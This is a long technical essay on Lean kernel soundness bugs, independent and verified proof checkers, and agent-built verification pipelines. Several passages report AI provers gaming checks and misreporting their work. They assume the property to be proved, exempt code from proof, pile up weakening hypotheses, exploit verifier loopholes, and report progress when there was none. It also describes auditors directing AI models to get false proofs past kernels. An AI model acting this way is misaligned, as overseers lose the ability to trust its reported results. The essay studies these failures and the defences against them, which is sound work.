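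Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks the label before the kernel sees the definition. The proof bypassed the front end with a small program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict such programs misguided, since an attacker could still write Lean's compiled proof files directly or modify memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the front end.

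Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. A Lean expression that extracts a field from a record includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and a corrected version came out a week before Gopinathan's report. The old nanoda accepted the malformed expression in Kumar's proof, and the official kernel never inspected it.

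The same proof worked on both bugs, which is odd so soon after the nanoda report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note in the Lean Language Reference, provides some evidence for this. It describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean released the fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar's repository appeared. Hulin's bug was less serious because an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel.

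### The bug hunt in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers search for more bugs, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had led to six fixes. Lean advises people to check proofs from strangers with a tool called comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof away from the supplier's code. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), only one of the six fixes concerned a soundness bug that affected people who follow this advice. That bug caused the kernel to treat certain types as if they could not be propositions.

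The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the more serious bugs that followed. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal, which sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions but never accepts unequal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the pairs it had found equal and grouped them, so that if A equalled B and B equalled C, it also treated A and C as equal. The test could therefore fail for A and C if the kernel compared them first, but pass if it had already compared the other two pairs. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of "False".

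Another bug let users extract data from proofs in cases where Lean's kernel should have stopped them. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if one proof contained "true" and another contained "false", extracting those values would make them equal. To prevent this, the kernel simplified an expression's type until it could determine whether the expression was a proposition. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not a proposition and allowed the extraction. After correcting this test, the developers had to make the same correction in another file that still contained the old version.

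Some bugs were in the software underneath the kernel. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could write a proof that made this count overflow, corrupting memory and producing a proof of "False". The developers also replaced an old version of an arithmetic library that gave wrong results in rare cases.

The table lists the faults that could let a false proof past the official kernel even when the kernel runs in a separate process. It leaves out faults in the arithmetic library.

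| Fault in the official kernel | Release with the fix | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked label (Collatz) | 28 July | A week-old version did, through a different bug |
| Overlooked propositions | 10 August | No |
| Inconsistent equality test | 21 August | No |
| Data extracted from a proof | 21 August | Yes |
| Overflowing reference count | 21 August | No |

### Do independent checkers catch anything?

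Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Because stored proofs take up a lot of memory, Paulson compared keeping them for such checks to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down.

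Paulson also argues that systems with proof objects tend to put too much into the kernel. Isabelle's developers construct types such as lists and trees outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction. This takes far more work than adding the types to the kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems have had. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

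De Moura responded to the argument about checkers in a postmortem two days later. Fooling both programs took a different bug in each, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Nanoda also caught all the other bugs Selsam had found by then.

The overlooked propositions, and later the inconsistent equality test, answer Paulson's literal claim, because in both cases an independent checker rejects a false proof that the official kernel accepts. But the people who found these bugs were looking for them, and nanoda's rejection only confirmed what they already knew. Paulson could still fairly say that no independent checker has exposed a false theorem that somebody believed. That may be because hardly any such theorems have got past a kernel, so it is weak evidence for or against the value of independent checkers.

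De Moura's statement that nanoda had caught everything also went out of date within three weeks, when nanoda accepted the proof that extracted data. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, probably does not have that bug, according to the release notes. It did have the Collatz bug, because its code for defining types is a port of the official kernel's. So each checker seems to have lacked a bug that the other had.

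Paulson's case for smaller kernels is stronger. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles nested types, which Isabelle handles outside its kernel. Breitner thinks the theory behind Lean's nested types was always plausible but says the implementation involves "some hairy bookkeeping". This is a reason to move the bookkeeping out of the kernel.

### How much does a second checker add?

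Suppose two checkers each accept a bad proof once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept the same bad proof is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's errors occur on proofs that fool the other one too. Write *p* for the error rate and *β* for the shared fraction. The chance that both err is roughly

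$$\beta p+\bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 = 0.0001+0.00000081,$$

or about once in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. The shared errors account for almost all of it. If each checker became ten times as reliable and the shared fraction stayed the same, the pair would improve only tenfold, to one in 100,000. With independent errors the pair would improve a hundredfold. A third checker with the same shared errors would hardly help at all. To stay near one in a million, the checkers could share only about one error in 1,000.

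The best-known evidence on shared errors comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Researchers first proposed it in 1978, but its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because AI-written code is cheap.

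For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed.

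If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Some pairs were much worse than that. Program 8 failed 323 times and program 20 failed 936 times, so with independent errors they should have failed together

$$\frac{323\times 936}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.3$$

times. They failed together 323 times. Program 20, written at the other university, failed on every test that program 8 failed.

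About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. One task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers checked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Neither mistake was caused by the specification. People working separately tend to go wrong in the same hard parts of a problem, and Lean's typing rules may well be one of these parts for anyone who writes a kernel.

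Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were short, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience, although the program by the most experienced one also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shared faults look harder to detect in proof checkers than in these programs. Each program produced 241 results per test, so two programs that failed together might still have given different answers, which a voter could notice. A proof checker can be wrong about an invalid proof only by accepting it, so two checkers that are wrong about the same invalid proof will agree.

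Two good checkers rarely fail, so it is hard to measure how independent their failures are. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. The only data for Lean are the few faults in the table, and that sample is too small and unusual to support an estimate.

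The arithmetic also holds only if nobody chooses the cases. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated faults, one in each checker. This was possible because the label that the official kernel ignored could hold any expression, including one that exploited a bug in nanoda. If an attacker knows a fault in each checker and can exploit both in one proof, the chance that both checkers accept it is 100%, however rare errors are on ordinary proofs. A second checker still helps, because the attacker has to find a second fault. This is also why the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

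A company that runs several checkers needs a rule for disagreements. For a safety proof, it is better to reject anything that even one checker rejects than to follow the majority, as N-version systems often do. Knight and Leveson mention a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their outputs turned the lights red. Under such a rule, five independent checkers that each wrongly reject 1% of good proofs will together reject about 5%. A wrongly rejected proof about the folder gate delays the gate by a day or two while somebody finds out why, which is usually acceptable.

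### Testing a checker for missed alarms

A verification tool can raise a false alarm or miss a real error. False alarms are easy to notice because users investigate them and find nothing wrong, but a missed error gives users nothing to investigate. Testing for missed errors requires many inputs that are known to be bad.

Regehr and Livinskii (2024), in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, describe two ways to get them for Alive2. Compiler engineers use this tool to check that a compiler's rewritten version of a function still does the same thing as the original. The first method works as follows:

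1. A program called YARPGen generates a random function.
2. It makes a small random change to produce a second function.
3. The researchers run both and discard the pair if the results are the same.
4. They ask Alive2 whether the second function is a correct replacement for the first. Since the two are known to behave differently, Alive2 has missed an alarm if it raises no error.

The other method, which came about by accident, uses Minotaur, a tool that looks for faster versions of code. Minotaur tries a huge number of replacements, most of them wrong, and relies on Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 let one through, Minotaur would miscompile the program, and the program's tests would probably fail. Minotaur's developers regularly compile large open-source programs with it and run those programs' tests, which also checks Alive2 for missed alarms.

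Neither method found much. Regehr and Livinskii take this as good news but not as proof, since they suspect any remaining bugs are in features that neither method exercises well.

The Lean Kernel Arena ranks Lean checkers first by how many of its invalid proofs they wrongly accept. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* comes from the August hunt and combines the inconsistent equality test with extracting data from a proof. Official kernels from version 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accept it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows that nanoda now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, although the Arena also counts a crash as a rejection. A kernel that Claude Code wrote in a new language called Vow gets two of the 97 wrong, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*. Some of these tests were added because somebody had already found the bug, so a perfect score is weak evidence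 about unknown bugs.

An auditor can look for unknown bugs by asking a strong AI model to get a proof of "False" past the checker. Every success reveals a real bug, and the auditor needs no second tool to confirm that the proof is bad. Selsam did essentially this, and in a few weeks it exposed more than years of ordinary use had.

### A checker that comes with a proof

Lean's developers concluded that they needed a verified checker like Keel, which checks eBPF certificates. Carneiro had been verifying lean4lean for several years but had not finished. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the search for a quicker way to get a verified checker.

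On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to build a variant of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. The variant would have provided a guarantee for each proof it accepted, without requiring any proof about the checker itself. After a few weeks the program could handle much of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

The attempt left behind a useful tool, lean-inductive-models, which builds every kind of inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones and produces ordinary Lean proofs that the construction behaves correctly. Paulson recommends a very similar approach. The tool also catches both exploits based on the inconsistent equality test.

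Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it accepts. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's "heavy supervision". "Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A proposition is a type and its proofs are expressions of that type, so a proof of "False" would correspond to a member of the set for "False". That set is empty, so con-leche can never accept such a proof.

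Con-leche provides this guarantee without being slower than the official kernel. On Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Con-leche's proof depends on two things that it can't establish. It assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. It also relies on the official Lean kernel to have checked it correctly, and people had just found several bugs in that kernel. A mistake in the proof would have gone undetected only if it triggered one of the kernel's remaining bugs, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A sceptic can also check the proof with nanoda.

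The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, while the computer runs the compiled program. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) gives an example of how the two can differ. By Lean's definition, taking one byte of a text at an astronomically large position gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean has an optional command that accepts the results of compiled code as proof, so Ilunga could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on compiled code. But con-leche is itself a compiled Lean program, so a similar bug could affect it.

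Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and a machine-checked proof shows that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A mistake in the algorithm would appear in both programs, but con-leche's consistency proof makes such a mistake unlikely. The main remaining risk is a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, which con-ron avoids by using Rust's instead. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug. This is a better use of a second checker than hoping that two programs have different faults, because the developers chose the difference to cover a known weakness.

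Since Lean version 4.35.0, released by mid-October, a user can run a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, to check a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The command cannot yet handle the largest projects, some of which have tens of millions of lines.

In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people rushed to check it with con-leche. Verified kernels are particularly valuable for a proof like this, which comes from an AI system and may be too long for anyone to read.

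How much kernel bugs matter in practice depends on whether AI provers exploit them. Kevin Buzzard's Xena post about proofs checked in Lean describes two extreme views. Some people consider any theorem with Lean code definitely correct, while others think that passing Lean's check means little because the kernel has had bugs and AI systems cheat. Buzzard thinks the truth is in between. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, and dismisses the apparent cases as "publicity stunts". He is well placed to hear of such cases, but this is his impression, not the result of a systematic search. AI provers do sometimes take easier shortcuts. For example, one model working in Verus added the property it had to prove as an assumption. AI provers have also found kernel bugs when asked, so an auditor should treat a proof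 from a capable AI system as if it might exploit one.

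## Can AI agents build the checkers?

Claude wrote con-leche, the verified Lean checker, while one of Lean's developers supervised it closely. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, gave AI agents more autonomy. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026), he describes a system in which agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

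In network security, "zero trust" means that no device gets access merely because of its location on the network. Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or look for an easy way to get a passing verdict, and that any solver may be wrong. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for it.

Much of the work concerns Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus translates a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Lean's kernel, by contrast, checks a finished proof step by step. Anyone who relies on Verus therefore also relies on its translation and on z3, a large program that has had dozens of soundness bugs.

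### From specification to checker

For each type of certificate, agents start in Isabelle. They define what a formula means and which steps a certificate may contain, and then prove that the checker accepts a certificate only if the solver's claim is true. Isabelle checks the proof with its kernel and exports the checker as a program.

This reference checker is slow, so other agents write a second one in Rust and verify it with Verus. On the largest certificate in one test set, the Rust version was at least 30 times as fast. Its specification copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. Reviewers and tests compare the copy with the original, but nobody has proved that the two match.

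An agent that can't prove its program correct can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Philipp therefore freezes each specification after review. During the review, a person checks that the specification matches what was intended, and agents search it for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. After that, the system rejects changes to the file from the agents that write the program. If one of them finds the specification unworkable, it can report the problem with evidence.

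Freezing does not help if the specification was already wrong or incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example from an earlier project in which agents wrote part of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. An agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The program still passed every proof because no specification covered the order of the fields. It then failed on the first encrypted packet it exchanged with ordinary SSH software.

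Every product of the new system comes with what Philipp calls a trust manifest, which lists each unproved assumption, each unverified program that reads input files, and each tool whose output nobody checks, with a reason for each entry. A script compares the assumptions in the code with the list and raises an error if they differ. For the whole system, a person reviews about 5,100 lines of specifications and their copies, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The list also covers up to 9,800 lines of parsers, output code and process tools, which users have to trust too, although no person has read them.

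Tests that an agent runs on its own work don't count as evidence. Before the work becomes part of the system, a separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean copy, reruns the tests, and often adds its own counterexample.

### Taking z3 out of the trusted base

The verification of the Rust checkers seems circular. They exist so that nobody has to trust z3, but Verus relied on z3 to verify them.

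To break the circle, the agents first modified z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable". These certificates work like the two-step refutation of four clauses shown earlier, with extra rules for equations, numbers and statements about "all". One of Philipp's examples translates easily to the folder gate. Let *P*(*x*) mean that somebody has approved request *x*, and suppose a query contains

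$$a=b,\qquad P(a),\qquad \neg P(b).$$

The certificate first uses the rule that if *a* = *b*, then *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are both true or both false. Since *P*(*a*) is true, so is *P*(*b*), which contradicts the last statement. The checker confirms that each step follows one of the rules and that everything the certificate assumes is in the query. If z3 can't justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, and the checker rejects any certificate that depends on a hole.

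Philipp's system then runs Verus on the Rust checkers again with the modified z3, and gives the certificates to both the Rust checker and the Isabelle one. A faulty Rust checker might approve the certificates for its own verification. The Isabelle checker guards against that, because Isabelle's kernel checked its soundness proof without using z3 or Verus. If one of z3's answers had been wrong, the Isabelle checker would have rejected the certificate. Instead of trusting z3, one now has to trust Isabelle's kernel and the software that exports and compiles the checker.

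A certificate shows that z3 answered the query correctly, but Verus may have sent the wrong query. Verus translates a program in several stages. For the last stage, a validator exported from Isabelle recomputes the query from Verus's intermediate text and compares it with what z3 received. The earlier stages stay on the trust list. Philipp knows of three bugs in them, in the version of Verus that the agents used, and each lets Verus prove a false statement. Certificates don't expose these bugs, because z3 correctly answers the queries it receives. Philipp's own checkers are safe, because every certificate also has to pass a checker built without Verus. A company that verified the folder gate with Verus would not have this second check.

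### Results

All 3,726 queries from 20 crates (Rust packages) passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710, and the other 16 involve numbers treated as strings of bits, for which the system has only one checker. Checking took about as long as Verus's own verification, so getting certified answers takes roughly twice as long.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other people's programs. Of the 3,726 queries, 3,533 came from the three Rust checkers. The remaining 193 came from 17 small examples, nine from Philipp's own Verus tutorial and eight that an agent had written to explore Verus's features. Philipp acknowledges that the result shows only that the certificate format covers the code it was built for. A separate run on Verus's standard library, in which the system certified 95.9% of the proof obligations and left 87 to z3, is a better indication.

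AI provers can handle code from existing projects. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel et al., 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from open-source Rust systems, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of them. But people had written the specifications and often the intermediate lemmas. On the hardest project, the model solved only 41% of the tasks from which the researchers had removed the lemmas.

Philipp is the sole author and ran everything on one laptop alongside other work, so the timings are rough. Anyone with a similar machine can recheck the certificates and proofs. The accounts of how the agents behaved are harder to confirm, because nobody can repeat the process exactly.

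Outsiders have already confirmed some of the results, since the project found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers is drat-trim, a widely used program for checking SAT certificates. It treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 as −8. Given the two clauses

$$x_8,\qquad \neg x_{10},$$

with the second number written as −010, drat-trim sees "x₈" and "not x₈" and reports a contradiction. In fact both clauses hold if x₈ is true and x₁₀ is false. A companion program accepts a certificate that simply declares a contradiction and gives no hints at all.

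One of the solver bugs made z3 report that no set *B* contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. Another solver, clasp, reported that a problem with two solutions had none. Philipp notified most of the maintainers on 18 November. Three days later, the clasp maintainers had fixed both bugs in their program, and the z3 maintainers had fixed two of the three in theirs.

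A solver called Sundance has a subtler fault, which is that it ignores commands that withdraw earlier statements. If a user states that *x* = 1, withdraws this, and then states that *x* = 2, Sundance reports a contradiction and supplies a certificate. Philipp's verified SAT checker correctly accepts the certificate, because *x* cannot be both 1 and 2, but the user's problem contained only *x* = 2 by then. A checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

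### What the agents' own tests missed

To prove that the validator works, the agents had to define in Isabelle what Verus's intermediate language means. Separate agents reviewed these definitions six times and failed them four times, while the validator reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer built a working exploit using a specially written name that two parts of the system split into symbols differently. One part validated a query and the other certified a different one, so the system reported a false claim as both validated and certified. The agents corrected the code that reads the input, then compared the two parts on two million random or altered inputs and found no further disagreement.

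In another check, 18 errors were deliberately added to the parser for queries about bits and floating-point numbers. The agents' original tests missed 15. Three of those 15 could have led the system to certify a false claim, including one that made the parser confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". With 101 more tests, the agents caught all 18. This parser still has no second version to compare it with.

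Philipp also ran a trial with planted defects of several types:

| Type of planted defect | Planted | Missed at first | Missed after fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False SAT certificate | 5 | 0 | not rerun |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict from the output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fault in the translation from Verus to z3 | 39 | 0 | not rerun |

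The verified checkers caught every false certificate, and all 14 misses were in the ordinary code and procedures around them. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent chose the defects and the agents then wrote fixes for those specific defects.

Philipp's data do not show whether the agents made honest mistakes or cut corners to pass the tests. The repair is the same in both cases, but the number of faults still to be found may differ. Honest mistakes should turn up in tested and untested places alike, whereas an agent that is trying to pass will tend to leave faults in places the tests don't cover. The reviewing agents may not check those places either, since they mostly run the same model as the agents whose work they review. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though they worked separately. Philipp suggests using a second family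 of models for one member of each pair.

### Provers that assume the conclusion

In the earlier project, an agent clearly took a shortcut. It could not prove some required properties of an encryption program, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against such assumptions. The agent then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban all exemptions because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them.

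Other teams have seen similar behavior. In *AlphaVerus* (2024), a system that teaches itself to write verified Rust, the model learned to exploit loopholes in the verifier until its developers added a filter. One loophole was to assume "false", which makes anything provable. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a 2025 case in which a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. One of Lean's automatic proof commands sometimes failed to flag a missing proof, so incomplete proofs compiled. The model may not have intended to cheat, since training can reinforce whatever passes the check.

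Some shortcuts are harder to spot. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how Claude Code proved a theorem about charged plasma in Lean under Ilin's supervision. When a lemma was difficult, the agent added it to the theorem's hypotheses instead of proving it. Within four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Lean accepted each version, but the added hypotheses made the theorem weaker. Ilin told the agent to leave a visible gap in the proof rather than add a hypothesis, and the final theorem has 12 hypotheses.

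*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents renamed and repackaged one unproved hypothesis for about 150 rounds, while the file grew to thousands of lines. No false theorem got through, but the agents kept reporting progress when there was none.

Two simple checks catch most of these tricks. Suppose an agent has to prove statement *T*, that the folder gate never passes an unapproved write. It could tell the verifier to assume *T*, or it could change the statement to

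$$T\rightarrow T,$$

which is true of any gate. One check compares the statement with the original, and the other is the search for new assumption keywords described earlier. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, use both on Verus proofs.

Lean makes the search for assumptions easier, because it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and the theorem's statement matches the original byte for byte. *Ripple* (2026), a Lean library written mostly by AI agents, is checked with the axiom list rather than a text search, which raises false alarms when a comment mentions "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. Catching Ilin's 42 hypotheses would have required comparing the statement with the original, because hypotheses are part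 of the statement and don't appear in the axiom list.

These checks work only if the agent can't alter the statement before it is compared or tamper with the program that does the comparison. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) guards against a model that opens a comment in one block of code and closes it in a later block, so that the verifier skips the specification in between. Pegden has a person approve the statements before proving starts, and a separate program then runs Lean where the agents can't access it.

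Strelbytska and colleagues give the prover, the reviewing model and the checking scripts separate computer accounts. Only the scripts' account can accept a proof, and it records every verdict in a signed log that the prover can read but not change. In Philipp's system, the guards run under the agents' own account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp leaves this problem to future work, but separate accounts are an old remedy that takes little effort, and the design seems to allow them.

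Both checks take the original statement as given, so they can't detect a vacuous one, and many of the statements that Vempaty and colleagues examined were vacuous. One quick test for this is to run the verifier with an empty proof. An AI translator produced 13,608 statements that it judged provable, and Strelbytska and colleagues set aside 1,235 of them as trivial or vacuous.

Some vacuous statements pass this test because they need a real proof. One of the team's tasks was to prove that a group of computers never elects two leaders at once. The prover first offered a counterexample, but the reviewing model found that its first step was impossible. The prover then proved the statement, but only because a mistake in the protocol's description prevented any computer in a group of two or more from ever standing for election.

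## Does the chain of verifiers end?

In a letter published under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia described a puzzle for people who hoped to verify all important software. Suppose somebody writes an automatic verifier for programs in Euclid, a language designed for verification, and writes the verifier in Euclid too. The verifier is important software, so somebody ought to verify it. If they run it on itself and it prints "Verified", that alone is no reason to believe it, because a broken verifier that prints "Verified" for every input would pass too. If they use a second verifier, that one also needs verifying, "and so on, ad infinitum".

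The folder gate has the same problem. A kernel checks the proof about the gate, con-leche can check the kernel's result, and con-leche's proof relies on the official kernel. To stop somewhere, people can look for a program small enough to read, let several checkers confirm one another, or accept that they will have to trust something without proof.

### Stopping at a small program

HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, has a kernel of only about 400 lines. A patient programmer can read all of it. But reading a program carefully does not guarantee that its rules are right. In Harrison, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, the examples of past errors include a rule in early versions of HOL, the family of systems that HOL Light belongs to. The rule let users define a constant by a formula about an unspecified type α, even if the constant itself did not mention α. A user could define

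$$c \;=\; \text{“any two members of } \alpha \text{ are equal”}.$$

If α is a type with one member, *c* is true. If α is the type of truth values, *c* is false, because "true" and "false" differ. So true equals false, and every statement can be proved. The faulty rule is one line long and looks harmless.

Other dangers lie outside the 400 lines. The kernel is written in OCaml, which at the time let programs alter a text string after creating it, so a program could change the name of a constant inside a finished theorem. The kernel also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and Harrison has no complete answer for a sceptic who doubts those.

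Stopping at a small kernel still makes sense, because 400 lines of code are much easier to get right than a large solver. Another verifier helps only if it is easier to trust than what it checks.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

It would be convenient if a proof assistant could prove its own soundness. Two theorems of logic limit what such a proof can establish.

Let *T* be the logical system that a proof assistant uses. Write □*P* for "*T* has a proof of *P*", and *T* ⊢ *P* when *T* does prove *P*. Checking a proof is a calculation, so □*P* can be written as a statement of arithmetic, and *T* can have proofs about it. *T* is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1:

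$$\mathrm{Con}(T)\;=\;\neg\,\Box(0=1).$$

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any *T* that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. If *T* is consistent, then

$$T\nvdash \mathrm{Con}(T).$$

A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

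Löb's theorem (1955) is about individual statements:

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash \Box P\rightarrow P,\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash P.$$

The formula □*P* → *P* means "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". People who trust *T* believe this for every *P*. According to the theorem, *T* can prove the formula only for those *P* that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods make possible. *S* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. The argument then runs inside *T*:

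1. Suppose *T* has a proof of *S*. Then *T* also proves the equivalent statement □*S* → *P*.
2. *T* also proves □*S*, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation that *T* can carry out.
3. From these two, *T* proves *P*. So □*S* implies □*P*.
4. By the assumption, □*P* implies *P*. So □*S* implies *P*.
5. Step 4 is what *S* states, so *T* has now proved *S*. That makes □*S* provable, and step 4 yields *P*.

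Gödel's theorem follows if *P* is the statement 0 = 1. Then □*P* → *P* amounts to Con(*T*), so a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

These theorems rule out less than people sometimes think. A checker is sound if its program follows the rules of *T* and those rules never lead to a false statement. The first condition is an ordinary fact about a program, and *T* may well be able to prove it, but proving the second requires an assumption that goes beyond *T*.

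### Checkers that verify themselves, almost

Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, and got round Gödel's theorem in two ways. One was to weaken the system under examination, by removing the axiom that an infinite type exists. The other was to strengthen the system doing the proof, by adding an axiom *I* about large sets:

$$\vdash_{\mathrm{HOL}}\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{HOL}-\{\infty\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad I\vdash_{\mathrm{HOL}}\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{HOL}).$$

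Both proofs interpret each type as a set. Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough. There are two truth values, and if one type has *m* members and another has *n*, there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup> functions from the first to the second, which is also finite. All these sets fit inside one infinite set, and ordinary HOL has one. With the axiom of infinity, the types include the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any single set is big enough to hold them all, so *I* supplies one. Standard set theory proves *I*, so anyone who accepts that theory has no special reason to doubt *I*.

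Proving that HOL with *I* is consistent would need a still stronger system, so the logical chain never reaches a system that justifies itself. This matters less in practice than it sounds, since kernel bugs rarely come from set theory. Almost all the programming bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called *x*, ignore it, and return a different variable of type α that is also called *x*. If a user replaces α with the type of truth values and the kernel does not rename one *x*, the function returns its own input. A bug like this produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even the weaker result covers it.

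HOL Light might have accepted a false soundness theorem because of a bug. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would affect this particular proof, and notes that HOL Light can export its proofs for Isabelle to check. The model had larger gaps. Harrison had translated the OCaml code into logic by hand, and had left out the rules for definitions, the same rules that had caused the contradiction about *c*.

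In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the definitions and proved that a version of the kernel written in CakeML, another language, follows the rules. Kumar (2016) describes this kernel together with CakeML's verified compiler. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Paulson recommends, grew out of this work. Its makers used HOL4, a related system, to prove that Candle's machine code prints only true theorems, given an assumption about sets much like Harrison's.

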